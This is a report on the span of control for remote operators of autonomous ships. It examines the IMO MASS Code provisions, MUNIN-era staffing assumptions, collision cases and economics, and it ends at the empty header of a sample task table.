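# How many autonomous ships one remote operator can safely supervise

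## Why people ashore supervise autonomous ships

An autonomous ship is one that can operate to some degree without human action. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets safety rules for shipping, calls it a Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship (MASS). The term covers both crewed ships whose software has taken over some of the crew's work and ships with nobody on board. Ships with nobody on board are still rare, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), though more are on trial each year.

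People still watch over a ship that has no crew. They work in a Remote Operations Centre (ROC), a place away from the ship from which some or all of its functions can be operated. Older papers call it a shore control centre. A remote operator is a qualified person who operates some or all of a ship's functions from an ROC. The master is the one person responsible for the ship at a given moment, and may be on board or ashore. These terms follow IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a non-mandatory code for cargo ships that took effect on 1 July 2026. This report also uses "span of control", a term from management studies, to mean the number of ships that one remote operator supervises at the same time.

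### A voyage from berth to berth

The voyage starts with a plan that sets out the route, waypoints and speeds. An operator in the ROC uploads it to the ship, or the navigation software drafts it. In either case, under the MASS Code, the software should not be able to use the plan until the master has checked and approved it. Leaving the berth needs close attention. MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned ships that ran from 2013 to 2015, expected that mooring would probably take one operator's full attention for each ship (recounted in Porathe, 2023, *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*).

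Once the ship is clear of the harbour, the software keeps it on the route within set limits. It combines the ship's sensor data into a picture of the surrounding traffic, predicts where the other ships will go, and changes course or speed to avoid them. If conditions require the ship to deviate from the plan, the software alerts the master.

A data link carries camera and radar images, the ship's position and the state of its machinery to the remote operations centre (ROC). The operator should also be able to see how well the link is working and whether the ship is still inside its Operational Envelope. The envelope describes the ship's capabilities and the limits within which it may operate, such as wind strength, type of waters and traffic density. When another ship calls by radio, the software may answer the call or relay it ashore.

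An operator with several ships looks at only part of this at a time. SEAMLESS, a research project whose partners demonstrated fleet supervision in the Oslofjord in 2026, built screens that show only the most critical information while all is well. When one ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts the crew ashore and rearranges the screens to show that ship in full, according to Krogness in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*.

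Most of the time, then, the operator watches. Two events end the watching. In a handover, the automation detects a problem and passes control to the operator. In a takeover, the operator detects the problem and takes control from the automation. (Passing a ship from one operator or centre to another is a different matter, a transfer between operators.)

The operator can then intervene slightly or drastically. If the software proposes a manoeuvre, the operator only has to advise, by accepting it, rejecting it or picking another. The operator can also upload a new plan and leave the ship to follow it. A stronger intervention is to steer the ship directly, by anything from typing in a heading and speed to moving a joystick. Porathe doubts that people who lost their ship-handling skills long ago could manage a fully manual mode, and thinks entering a heading and speed is safer. Lastly, the operator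 can order a fallback state, a predefined state for a ship that cannot stay within its Operational Envelope, such as stopping and holding its position, or anchoring. The ship should also be able to enter such a state unaided.

Writers sort these activities into modes, though the names vary. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) separates remote control, in which the operator steers in real time, from remote supervision, in which the operator monitors and intervenes only when necessary. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes four modes for a remote operation center (ROC) listed in ISO/TS 23860, an international specification. They range from direct control of a single ship to "strategic control", in which the operator gives instructions to a whole fleet. *The rise of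 automous shipping*, by the classification society DNV, distinguishes decision support, in which the system advises and the person acts, from supervised autonomy, in which the system acts without waiting for an acknowledgment and the person can step in.

Only supervision makes a span of control above one plausible. An operator who is steering one ship has very little attention for a second.

### The case for a human supervisor

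Electronic charts, satellite positioning and an autopilot already keep many ships off the rocks without anyone steering. Avoiding other ships is harder, partly because of how the law is written. The international collision regulations, known as COLREGs, require action "in ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship", and Rule 2(a) holds navigators to the ordinary practice of seamen as well as to the written rules. None of these phrases specifies a distance or a number of minutes. A programmer has to choose one, and as Porathe points out, the right value depends on the fairway, the weather, the traffic and how close the land is. Two ships that meet must also choose manoeuvres that fit together, often without speaking to each other. An experienced mariner can foresee when a gap that the software computes as efficient may look like a provocation to the other ship's crew.

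Autonomous ships will also encounter situations that their software's designers did not foresee. Under the MASS Code, an autonomous system should detect when it has left the conditions for which it was designed, but a faulty sensor may prevent it from doing so. If a satellite receiver gives a false position, the chart display can still look normal. A person who compares the chart with the radar image of the coast may catch the error.

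Porathe uses the cruise ship Viking Sky as an example of what can happen when an automatic system acts without human approval. In March 2019, in a storm off the Norwegian coast with 1,373 people on board, the ship's diesel generators shut down automatically because their lubricating oil was low. The shutdown protected the engines but left the ship drifting towards shoals, and at the worst point it was ten minutes and one ship's length from grounding. Porathe argues that the crew should have had the option to defer the shutdown, since sheltered water was only half an hour away. He was working from an interim accident report and press coverage, so the causes he gives are probable ones. The case also shows the limits of human oversight. The engine control room had acknowledged 18 low-oil alarms that morning, each of which cleared within seconds, and the ship sailed on. Engineers on board got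 the generators running again, which nobody in a ROC could have done by hand.

A ship that receives a distress call may be obliged to help, and a person has to judge whether it can and how. The MASS Code therefore calls for a plan that lets the master assist even from ashore. It also calls for a human master in every mode of operation, so that someone always has the authority to intervene and is accountable for the result.

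People still write the software for autonomous ships, maintain their sensors and sit in the ROC, so the Norwegian manufacturer Kongsberg goes too far when it claims, on its page *autonomous ships*, that autonomous systems can operate without the risk of human error. Removing the crew removes a source of error, but it also removes people who could improvise a recovery, and Porathe is right that the net effect on safety is not self-evident. Stig Ole Johnsen, a safety researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, similarly argues in Aarset (2026), *Book Review*, that such systems become safer when designers understand the work operators have to perform and build the technology around it.

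### The case against relying on one

All of this assumes that the supervisor is paying attention, but Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) doubts that people monitor well. Its annual report for 2024 called for a radical rethink of the human watchkeeper's role after a run of collisions, including one in which the container ship Solong struck the anchored tanker Stena Immaculate in the North Sea. According to IIMS's *UK MAIB Annual Report 2024 published*, "humans do not make good monitors", and people with too little to do will find something else to occupy them. MAIB based this judgment on accidents involving conventional ships rather than on an experiment, and two of the accidents were still under investigation at the time. But those watchkeepers were on board the ships in danger, and it is hard to see why people supervising from ashore would be more vigilant.

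Remote operators can be overloaded as well as bored. In an article for HANSA, a German shipping magazine, Porathe describes an operator who has watched well-functioning ships for weeks and must absorb a flood of information at once when the alarm sounds. The operator may also be busy with another ship, or the link may fail just when the ship needs help. Even Kongsberg concedes that connectivity remains a key challenge, particularly on the open ocean. Porathe concludes that designers should assume the ROC could be empty, and that every ship must always have a fallback of its own. The MASS Code puts more emphasis on the operator. It starts from the premise that operation without any human interaction has limits, and expects operators always to be able and prepared to take over. A ship can satisfy both demands, but a proposal that treats the operator and the fallback as substitutes, and so accepts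 a weak fallback or an overstretched operator, satisfies neither.

A supervisor can also intervene too late. In July 2024 the tanker Hafnia Nile, travelling at 14 knots in the South China Sea, hit the anchored tanker Ceres I, and the fire killed one person. The officer in charge had left the wheelhouse at about 05:40 to write reports in the chartroom, on the other side of a curtain. He came back at 06:01, saw the other ship very close, switched to manual steering and put the rudder hard over. The ships collided at 06:02, according to The Maritime Executive's *Singapore Cites Fatigue, Manning and Safety Culture in Fatal 2024 Accident* (2026). He was also badly short of sleep, so distraction was not the only cause. Still, he had full authority and working controls a few steps away, but returned with only about a minute to act. An operator ashore who is absorbed in one ship could similarly notice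 danger to another too late.

A late intervention can also do harm. If the software has begun a turn to starboard and the other ship has adjusted to it, an operator who orders a turn to port on incomplete information disrupts a manoeuvre that was working. The Hafnia Nile case does not show this happening, but investigators have worried about the quality of help from shore. After the cargo ships Verity and Polesie collided in 2023, killing five people, the MAIB's chief inspector said that the operators of vessel traffic services, the shore stations that give ships safety information, must consider whether their interventions are "timely and appropriate", according to Isle of Man Today's *Damning report into fatal collision which led to sinking of Manx-registered vessel*. He mainly blamed the two ships, which had accepted passing close to each other unnecessarily.

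### Why owners want one person to watch several ships

Shipowners have pressing reasons to move supervision ashore, because crews are a large running cost and officers are scarce. A 2021 industry report cited by Krogness estimated a shortfall of around 89,000 officers by 2026. Work ashore may attract people who cannot or will not spend months at sea. Much of an ocean passage also consists of long watches on an empty sea, where paying one person to watch one ship looks wasteful. MUNIN envisaged one operator supervising six ships in such waters and fewer in complex ones.

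The savings from autonomous ships are uncertain. *A framework for the economic environmental feasibility assessment of short sea shipping* (Dantas and Theotokatos, 2023) estimated that converting a Norwegian coastal cargo ship to sail autonomously would cut its lifetime cost by 1 to 12 per cent, so the investment might or might not be worthwhile. MUNIN's *New Ship Designs for Autonomous Vessels* concluded that refitting a bulk carrier to sail unmanned would cost too much for the benefit. *False economy*, a 2021 column in Baird Maritime, asked whether the extra equipment and the mariners ashore might together cost more than an ordinary crew.

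That last doubt explains the pressure to have each operator supervise more ships. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four people at 40 hours each, before leave and sickness. If each post covers one ship, much of the wage bill has just moved ashore. Adding a second ship halves the cost of supervision per ship. The savings then shrink quickly, and going from five ships to six saves only a thirtieth of the cost of a dedicated operator per ship. The commercial argument is therefore strongest for the first one or two added ships and weak for later ones.

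### Three numbers that pass for one

Suppose the screens in a remote operations centre (ROC) show twelve ships, and the operator on watch is legally responsible for four of them. Two of the four are approaching harbours, and if both get into difficulty within the same few minutes, the operator can help only one. Twelve, four and one could each be called the number of ships this person supervises. The first depends on the screens and the second on law and company procedure. Only the third measures how many ships the operator can help in an emergency, and it is the hardest to determine.

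Published accounts seldom make clear what their ship counts measure. In MarineLink's *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, the survey company Ocean Infinity describes several vessels working in the Middle East under one control centre ashore. Without the number of operators on watch, this doesn't show how many ships each operator supervises. Krogness reports that one chief engineer in a ROC oversees three ships. This is a real figure, but the navigators and captains are still on board, so it is no precedent for navigation. The MUNIN research project's figure of six ships was an expectation for a quiet ocean.

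The number of ships one person could rescue at once also changes during a shift, depending on the traffic, the weather and the operator's other tasks. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a paper on hazard detection for autonomous vessels, cites a controlled study in which operators did worse with three vessels than with one, which is some evidence that the number is small. Owners can still assign more ships than that if someone else takes over the surplus. The SEAMLESS partners plan to pass responsibility to another crew ashore if several ships run into trouble together. The number assigned then depends on whether that second crew is free and how quickly it can understand a ship it has not been watching.

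## What the rules demand of one person responsible for several ships

No international rule sets how many ships one person may be responsible for. IMO came closest to addressing the question in April 2023, when a joint working group of its safety, legal and facilitation committees accepted in principle that one master could be responsible for several autonomous ships at the same time. Some delegations named exceptions, including emergencies, congested waters and sensitive marine areas, but the group left the conditions to the committees. The Maritime Safety Committee, which adopts IMO's safety codes, agreed with the group a few weeks later.

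The group was discussing masters, and a master need not be the operator who keeps watch. One master could be responsible for six ships while three operators each supervise two of them. A rule on how many ships a master may have would therefore not determine how many an operator may supervise, or vice versa.

### The conditions that never came

Two years later the committees had not begun a detailed discussion, according to Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), a draft submission that also listed the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom and organisations of shipmasters, transport workers and nautical professionals as sponsors. The sponsors called the point critical for defining the master's role in routine work and in emergencies, but they wanted to finish the chapter on manning and training first. They proposed that the Code keep the existing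 principles of safe manning, and that work on one master for several ships wait for the experience-building phase, a period after adoption in which governments and industry gather evidence on how the Code works. That was a sensible way to get a code adopted, but it left the accepted principle without any conditions.

The German draft came close to setting a limit in one sentence, which called for interfaces that would not overburden remote operators with an "excessive" or "unsafe" number of systems (the sponsors had not yet chosen between the two words). The adopted Code has no equivalent sentence. It keeps only a line in an annex, under which the applicant's summary of who does what should make it possible to evaluate the operators' expected workload.

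IACS, the international association of the classification societies that survey and certify ships, found the same gap in draft certificates prepared by China. The certificate for an ROC paired one centre with one ship. In its *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026), IACS expected that a single workstation might connect to several ships under certain conditions, and asked for a form that allowed for this. It also asked for an explanation of the entry "remote operation capacity", which the draft Code did not define. That entry might have become the place to record how many ships a centre can handle. The adopted forms no longer contain the expression, and the certificate still names a single ship.

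A master responsible for six ships would have to delegate many tasks. In autumn 2025, an IMO working group discussed the delegation of the master's tasks. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), the committee then saw no need for separate provisions on delegation "at this stage".

### No maximum, but places to write one

The Code that IMO adopted in May 2026 sets no maximum number of ships per operator, master or centre in its chapters, certificate forms or two annexes. The closest provision is a sample limit of "X" ships within six nautical miles, which applies to the traffic around an autonomous ship. The forms have a space for the number of centres approved for a ship, but none for the number of ships a centre operates.

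Nearly all the paperwork deals with one ship at a time:

| Document | What it covers | What it reveals about shared operators |
|---|---|---|
| MASS Safety Certificate and its record | One ship | Which centres may operate the ship, but not what else they operate |
| ROC certificate and its record | One centre's operation of one ship | Any limits entered in a free-text box |
| Minimum safe manning document for the centre | One ship | The people this ship needs ashore, but not whether other ships rely on the same people |
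| MASS ROC Master Plan | All the ships of a centre that operates several | How watchkeeping and other tasks fit together |

Suppose a centre operates four ships registered in four different countries, known as their flag states, and each ship's manning document requires one navigator on watch ashore. Each flag state could check its own ship's document, find one navigator on duty and conclude that the requirement was met, even if all four were counting the same person.

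The master plan ("master" here means "overall", not the captain) is the safeguard against this. Under paragraph 5.9.4 in Part II of the Code, every flag state that has issued one of the manning documents should approve the plan. The four flag states in the example would all have to accept the same arrangement, so the most cautious could in effect set the limit for the shared watch. But the Code provides no form for the plan and specifies little about its contents beyond "watchkeeping and other tasks", so a flag state that wants to know how many ships each operator supervises overnight will have to ask.

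Under paragraph 5.9.6, manning decisions should take account of degraded operation, fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation, so a plan based only on the workload of a quiet night is incomplete. The flag state may attach conditions to its approval. The free-text box in the centre's record is an obvious place for a limit on ships per operator, since the form gives the human element and the number of control stations as examples of limits. Any differences between modes of operation and between normal and degraded states also go on the form, so a flag state could enter one figure for supervision in open water and a lower one for a ship with a failing data link.

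Adding a ship can reopen approvals that a centre already holds. Paragraph 6.4.2 covers changes to the assumptions behind an approval, and gives the example of a centre whose operators are approved to control one ship. If the company adds a second, it "may be necessary" to review those assumptions. The wording is weak, and the flag state decides how much of the risk assessment the company must repeat. Still, in this example the second ship also counts as a change for the first, whose operator now has less attention to give it. Adding a ship is therefore not a matter for the new ship's flag state alone.

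The Code is firmer about masters. Each ship should have one master at any given time, but no provision limits a master to one ship. Similarly, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges the flag state to ensure that each ship is in the charge of a qualified master and officers, but two ships with the same master arguably satisfy that wording.

One provision does restrict sharing a master between ships. If there are crew or other persons on board, the master should be on board too, so nobody can be master of two ships that both have people on them at the same time. Read literally, this means that if a repair team boards one of four empty ships, that ship would need a master of its own. The provision is also hard to reconcile with the chapter on search and rescue, under which survivors picked up by a ship should have the means to communicate with the centre ashore. The drafters presumably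 did not expect a master to join the survivors on board.

### Ready for every ship, all the time

Paragraph 8.7.2 is the most demanding provision for an operator shared between ships. Under it, operators should always be ready to take over, and able to do so without risk to the outcome of the task. It makes no exception for an operator who is busy with another ship.

If the paragraph applies to one ship at a time, as a company could argue, an operator who is ready to take over any one of four ships complies only until one of them needs help. The operator is then not ready to take over the other three, unless the task on the first ship is light enough to leave attention to spare. Approving a suggested change of course might be that light, but steering a ship through traffic is not. Compliance therefore depends on what the operator has to do in a takeover, not only on the number of ships.

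Paragraph 8.7.4 adds that the operator should have "ample time" and enough information to establish situational awareness before assuming responsibility and exercising control. Situational awareness means perceiving what is happening on and around the ship, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. IMO did not define "ample" in minutes, and neither do the collision regulations, which also use the word.

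The rules are more exact about equipment. Under paragraph 16.5 in Part III, the means of overriding the navigation system should be simple to operate, independent of the system they control, and able to give control immediately. A centre can time the override to show that it is immediate. But an instant override is of little use to an operator who has just turned from another ship and does not yet know why this one is altering course. The equipment has to respond at once and the operator needs time to think, so both provisions can be met only if the warning comes early enough, and testing the override does not show whether it does.

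Under the watchkeeping provisions, each ship should have an appropriate and effective watch. The collision regulations, which autonomous ships must also follow, require every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times. Both duties apply in full to each ship, even when several share an operator. The Code also lets a flag state treat a centre as a place directly associated with the ship's bridge, so that international watchkeeping standards for seafarers may apply to remote operators. IMO reported that one delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience of such centres to decide whether they could count as part of the bridge, but the working group kept the provision. Those standards were developed for officers who each stood watch on one bridge, so a flag state that applies them ashore must decide how one officer can keep watch for several ships at once.

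The Code also has a provision against boredom, under which companies should design watchkeeping duties that maintain "operational attentiveness". An owner could fairly argue from this that one quiet ship gives an operator too little to do, but it doesn't follow that four ships give the right amount. Four uneventful voyages may be just as dull as one, until the operator has to deal with events on two ships at once.

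The master should approve the initial voyage plan, and then every modification before the navigation system uses it. The master should also receive alerts from the ship at all times. If a storm forces four ships under one master to change their routes, the master has four amended plans to approve, perhaps while alerts are coming in. This can happen even when no ship is in distress and each request is routine on its own.

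### When one of the ships has an emergency

Several provisions in the chapter on alerts provide for operators who divide their attention among ships. Under paragraph 13.4.2, a workstation that presents alerts from several ships should sort them by ship and let the operator delegate the alerts of selected ships to another workstation. Under the next paragraph, once an emergency alarm is active, "dedicated human operators, including the master" should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over.

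Suppose one person supervises ships A, B, C and D, is also the master of all four, and fire breaks out on A. If "dedicated" means working on that ship and no other, this person must now work only on A. But paragraph 8.7.2 still calls for someone who is ready to take over B, C and D, so somebody else has to take on those three. On this reading, anyone handling an emergency can supervise only one ship, although no provision states this outright.

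On a looser reading, the statement that operators "should be able to" take control describes a capability and does not require them to drop all other work. "Dedicated" might mean only designated in advance. The company could also hand ship A to a standby team, leaving the first operator with three ships (B, C and D) instead of four.

That solution works better for operators than for masters, because the paragraph specifically names the master. If one person commands all four ships, either that person stays with A and the other three ships need a new master, or A gets a new master during the fire. Under paragraph 14.2.1, an incoming master should have enough time to establish situational awareness and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre before taking responsibility. An emergency leaves little time for this. A company can meet both demands only by preparing in advance, for example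 by keeping a second master available who already knows the ships.

A company might instead make an available operator a condition of each ship's Operational Envelope. The Code appears to allow this, because its list of what an envelope should contain is open-ended. When the fire on A occupied the operator, ships B, C and D would be outside their envelopes and would enter a fallback state. The company would be acknowledging the operator's limits, but three undamaged ships would stop or anchor because a fourth was on fire, and the company would have to show that each could do so safely wherever it was.

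The provision on dedicated operators also depends on the type of alarm. The Code adopts the basic principles of IMO's standards for bridge alerts, in which an emergency alarm signals immediate danger to people or to the ship, and an ordinary alarm ranks below it. Paragraph 13.4.4 classes abnormal conditions that concern more than one ship as ordinary alarms. Two ships in moderate difficulty would therefore call for prompt attention but would not by themselves trigger the provision. This is a weakness, because two or more ships that need the same operator at once can overload that person before any of them reaches an emergency.

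The strict reading is safer for anybody who has to approve how many ships one operator may supervise. It does not forbid one operator from supervising four ships in normal conditions, but it requires the plan to name who looks after the other three from the first minute of an emergency. If the plan leaves them with the operator handling the emergency, it falls short of paragraph 8.7.2 under any reading of "dedicated".

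An operator who delegates a ship's alerts to another workstation remains responsible for the ship until someone transfers that responsibility. A colleague who has accepted the alerts but cannot yet steer the ship only partly replaces the operator. Under the Code's technical provisions for transfers between operators, two places should never be able to control a ship at the same time, it should be clear both ashore and on board which place has control, and control should not be lost during the transfer.

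### Responsibility without the means to exercise it

The legal criticism of giving one master several ships is that it can create a capability gap. The master is fully responsible for each of the four ships but may be able to act for only one of them. If one ship collided, investigators would find that it had a named and qualified master with working controls, who was operating another ship at the time.

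IMO anticipated part of this objection. It says that the master should have the means to intervene when necessary, that manning should be sufficient to respond effectively to emergencies, and that the company's safety management system should take account of the stresses on the people involved. These provisions place duties on the company and the flag state, so a master who could not act is not necessarily the only one at fault.

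A company can most easily prove "means to intervene" by demonstrating the equipment on one ship at a time. It can show that the override works on ships A, B, C and D without showing that the master could use two of the overrides within the same five minutes. A flag state that wants that assurance has to ask for evidence that the master can intervene when several ships need attention at once.

The Code preserves the long-standing principle of the master's overriding authority, which means the company may not prevent the master from making decisions that safety requires. One could argue that this covers declining another ship, or giving one back when the weather worsens. No provision says so, and a master working ashore, with a manager in the next room, may find it awkward to test the point during a busy watch. A written right to refuse or return a ship, in the company's own procedures, would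 be more useful than relying on this argument. Someone else would have to be available to take over a returned ship.

The lack of rules on delegation widens the gap. The Code calls for clear lines of authority between the people on board and ashore, and it reserves some acts to the master, such as approving the voyage plan. It leaves much else open, so a master of several ships could delegate nearly everything to operators and remain answerable for what they do. Command has always worked this way on large ships, but a captain asleep in a cabin can be on the bridge within a minute or two and see the situation from the window. A master ashore has to reconstruct it from screens, possibly for a ship that has needed no attention for days.

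### Why the Code has goals where a number might be

A fixed maximum number of ships per operator would be easier to apply than any of these provisions. An inspector could count ships and operators, and an owner would know the limit before ordering equipment.

There are still good reasons for the rules not to set a maximum number of ships. A limit of three might be needlessly strict for slow ships on an empty ocean and far too generous for three ships entering the same harbour. It also wouldn't account for how much the software can do unaided or how early it gives warning. A goal-based rule, which specifies the result but not the means, can allow for these differences. According to IMO, delegations at the May 2026 session warned against unintended regulatory barriers while technology and experience are still developing. A published maximum would probably also become a norm, with owners treating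 permission for three ships as proof that three were safe.

Under the Code, an autonomous ship should be as safe as a conventional ship is expected to be. The officer of the watch on a conventional ship never has to choose between two ships, so an applicant who wants one operator to supervise several must show that better sensors, better software or help from colleagues make up for the divided attention. The Code does not say how to measure this, which is the main weakness of goal-based rules. Two flag states could approve different numbers of ships per operator for identical ships on the same route, and no one could tell from the text which was wrong.

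Flag states also differ in their ability to judge owners' proposals. Delegations pointed out that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee autonomous ships. If one flag state rejects an owner's proposal, the owner can register the ship with another, which may have fewer people able to question the calculation. Having every flag state involved approve a shared master plan offers some protection, but none if all the ships fly the same flag.

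The goal-based method does not fully explain why the Code sets no limit on ships per operator. The manning and watchkeeping provisions are in Part II, and the committee describes Parts I and II as prescriptive and only Part III as goal-based. The drafters could have included a limit there or, better, a procedure for deriving one. The Code could leave the number open and still require every applicant to state how many ships each operator will supervise in each phase of the voyage, the evidence for that figure, and who takes over the other ships when one needs the operator's full attention. Flag states can already require applicants to provide all of this.

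They can also go further than the non-mandatory Code, which only invites governments to apply it as far as practicable to autonomous ships below 500 gross tonnage. Britain has separate guidance on manning small remotely operated vessels, notice MGN 703, which is the first document to consult for such a vessel under the British flag. A coastal state could still object to a span of control that the flag state has approved. During the May session, one state reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters.

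### The timetable to a mandatory code

The conditions left open in 2023 should now emerge from the experience-building phase, which has started slowly. The working group had no time in May 2026 to discuss a framework for the phase, so the committee invited proposals for its 112th session, due in December 2026. The draft instructions for that session include a reporting template, specifications for a shared data store, and requests to IMO's specialist sub-committees. Until the committee settles these, governments have no agreed way to report what they learn about shared operators.

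The committee aims to adopt a mandatory code in 2030, which would enter into force in 2032. Several delegations called this unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption, which it may revisit. For training and watchkeeping, the plan is to start with the general provisions of the present Code, add guidance during the experience-building phase, and set mandatory standards later. Anyone who sets a span of control in the next few years will probably have no binding international standard to follow.

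Governments and industry have proposed several ways to collect the evidence. South Korea proposed three stages, modelled on the phase IMO used for its rules on ballast water. Japan suggested a standard feedback form, and the industry association One Sea asked for standardised data and strict deadlines. Other delegations feared that reporting would become a burden, or that meeting the target date would take priority over the quality of the rules.

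The details of the template will matter more for shared supervision than the number of stages. Japan's trials, for example, involved four vessels and two centres, but those totals do not show how many ships each operator supervised. A useful report would state how many ships each operator was assigned at the time of an event, what else that operator was doing, and who took over the other ships. It would also include the uneventful hours, because incidents alone cannot show whether operators with three ships have them more often than operators with one.

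## Defining the operator's job before choosing a number

A number of ships per operator means little until someone has defined what the operator does. The usual tool is a task analysis, which lists every task in a job, what triggers it, how often it occurs and how long it takes. Writers on remote operation often skip this step. *Role of Onshore Operation Centre and Operator in Remote Controlled Autonomous Vessels* (2024) describes the operators' main function and workflow as "usually missing in the literature".

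The MUNIN project published more than most, so we can reconstruct the operator's job that its figure of six ships was based on. People within the project had more than one such job in mind.

### What MUNIN's operator had to do

A specification starts with the functions the operator supervises, which may be navigation, machinery, cargo or some mixture. MUNIN's operators were navigators who could call an engineer. Cargo was a small part of their job because the project had chosen a dry bulk carrier, whose cargo needs little attention at sea. Their job would have been different on a ship full of refrigerated containers. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) training curriculum puts cargo monitoring in a separate module from keeping watch over a fleet.

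The next thing to define is what the software does alone. In *Process map for autonomous navigation*, Bruhn, Burmeister and colleagues (2013) sorted the work of a conventional bridge into seven groups, from voyage planning to emergencies, and worked out which tasks could stay on the ship. They left the steering and nearly all of the lookout to the ship, and gave people ashore most of the voyage planning, the voice radio, the weekly chart updates and the approval of any departure from the voyage plan.

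That last task could be trivial or exhausting. According to MUNIN's *Research in maritime autonomous systems*, the navigation system in the final design could adjust the route by itself, within set limits, to avoid traffic or bad weather. The two descriptions are compatible if the approved plan includes a corridor in which the ship may move freely, but then the number of interruptions depends on the corridor's width. A ship that needs approval for every avoiding turn may contact the operator several times an hour in busy water, while one with a wide corridor might not need to all day.

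A specification should also cover how much time the ships spend in each mode of operation. Rødseth (2014), in *Control centre for unmanned ships*, described four for MUNIN:

| Mode | What the ship does | What people ashore do |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous execution | Follows the plan and sends periodic updates | Monitor its status |
| Autonomous control | Adapts the plan to a known type of event | Investigate, and acknowledge the decision if necessary |
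| Remote control | Supplies navigational data | Steer it over a direct link |
| Fail to safe | Keeps itself safe for as long as it can | Monitor it and start planning a recovery |

The operator's job also depends on who is on board. MUNIN's bulk carrier had no crew in the open ocean, but a crew would board it for congested or restricted waters and for port, so the operator never had to dock the ship. Bruhn and colleagues also left out narrow channels and traffic separation schemes, the one-way lanes that keep ships apart in busy straits. The MUNIN researchers thought a ship could probably cross dense traffic only under direct monitoring.

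Finally, the specification should list the operator's other duties. Bruhn and colleagues had shore operators prepare the voyage plans, while MUNIN's cost model, published two years later, assigned this work to five planners on day shifts. The operator still handled the radio, and that workload is easy to underestimate. An officer on a bridge listens for calls to one ship, but MUNIN's operator would have answered for six, and two callers could be waiting for the same person without knowing it.

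### The shore centre and its staff

MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf (2015), in *Final Report*, described a workstation with six screens. One showed the condition of all the operator's ships. The others showed the dashboard, chart, steering data, radar and weather for a single ship, so the operator had to cycle through the fleet to see each one in detail. Six nautical officers helped the designers identify 145 items of information, which the dashboard arranged in nine panels. A green flag on a panel meant all was well, yellow meant attention was needed, and red meant immediate action was needed.

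An operator who saw a red flag could deal with it alone or ask the supervisor for help. The supervisor shared out the work and could bring in an engineer or the centre's captain. If a ship needed precise steering, the captain and the operator went to a separate situation room with a copy of the ship's bridge.

The operator still had work to do after calling for help, and was supposed to brief the captain or engineer on what had happened so far and then assist them. In the planned response to a faulty fuel pump, the engineer would analyse the fault, the captain would decide what to do, and the operator would carry out the decision. A task analysis that recorded only a one-minute call to the engineer would miss most of this work.

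The centre was to have one operator for every six ships. Each group of 30 ships would also have a supervisor, an engineer, a captain and a relief operator, as well as one situation room. With the five operators, that makes nine people for 30 ships, or 3.3 ships per person on watch. The figure of six ships per operator assumes that the other four people are there. The relief operator had a workstation for six ships and could take over a colleague's remaining five when that colleague went to the situation room, but the plan had nobody free to cover for a second operator who had to leave at the same time.

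The captain's position now looks even more doubtful than the operator's. MacKinnon and colleagues assumed that the captain would be legally responsible for every ship under the centre's command, as on a conventional ship. Under the MASS Code, that captain would be expected to approve every change to the voyage plans of 30 ships.

### Where the six came from

The figure of six ships per operator began as an assumption. Rødseth presented it under "General case (Assumptions)" in March 2014, half a year before the first simulator session, and MacKinnon and colleagues later called it the project's main hypothesis. The trials with mariners did not refute it, but they were inconclusive on whether one operator could manage six ships when two events happened at once.

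The ratio of six ships per operator did not come from the economics either. Kretschmann, Rødseth and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative assessment*, assumed this ratio when they costed a centre for 90 ships. They estimated that it would need 169 employees and a wage bill of about $116,000 per ship per year, against $945,000 saved on crew wages and related costs. On their wage scale, giving each operator three ships instead of six would add roughly $55,000 per ship per year, including the extra relief operators. Over 25 years, that would reduce the expected advantage of $7 million per ship by about $0.6 million. In a scenario without fuel savings, the advantage was only $1.1 million, and the change would remove about half of it. The business case was shaky for other reasons, especially the price of fuel, but it did not depend on six ships per operator.

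In the same study, Kretschmann and colleagues also costed an intermediate arrangement called "ship sitting", in which the officers stay on board but leave the bridge at night while somebody ashore keeps watch. In an emergency, an alarm calls the duty officer back. The person ashore doesn't need to steer, so the job is much lighter than supervising an empty ship. They still assumed the same six ships per operator, which is a stronger sign that nobody had derived the number from the work involved.

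Other early proposals went higher. Ottesen, in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operation of Autonomous Ships*, a student paper from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, mentioned an aim of up to ten ships at once and warned that it would strain human limits. He took the figure from another source rather than deriving it from the operator's tasks. He also cited the well-known estimate that people can hold about seven unrelated items in mind, give or take two. A single ship with a steering fault in traffic could give an operator that many items to track, so the estimate does not support a limit of six ships over one of ten.

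Six and ten are therefore hard to compare, because ten ships with planners, a relief operator and a situation room might be easier to supervise than six without them. Barthelsson and Sagefjord (2017), in *Autonomous ships and the operator's role in a Shore Control Centre*, found similar differences between three Scandinavian projects. MUNIN had a situation room. In AAWA, another concept study, a situation room was not a priority, so each operator had a few ships but probably more responsibility for them. ReVolt, a design for short coastal voyages, had no operators monitoring the ships, though it would need remote control as a backup. They also observed that MUNIN had worked hard on the design of its screens but very little on how the operator would use them.

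A fixed ratio of ships to operators is the wrong measure for some designs. *Intelligent Operator Support Concepts for Shore Control Centers* (2022) presents a system in which several operators share several ships, nobody monitors the ships constantly, and an algorithm assigns each task to an operator with capacity. To assess such a system, a regulator would need to know how often the ships need help and how many operators are available to give it.

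### A sample task table

The table below covers one ship with nobody on board. The software steers and avoids traffic at sea, an engineer looks after the machinery, and the operator keeps the navigational watch and answers the radio. The figures are illustrative and don't come from any trial or logbook. An applicant would have to replace them with times measured at the operator's centre.

| Operator's task | Ocean passage | Coastal passage | Entering port |
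|---|---|---|---|
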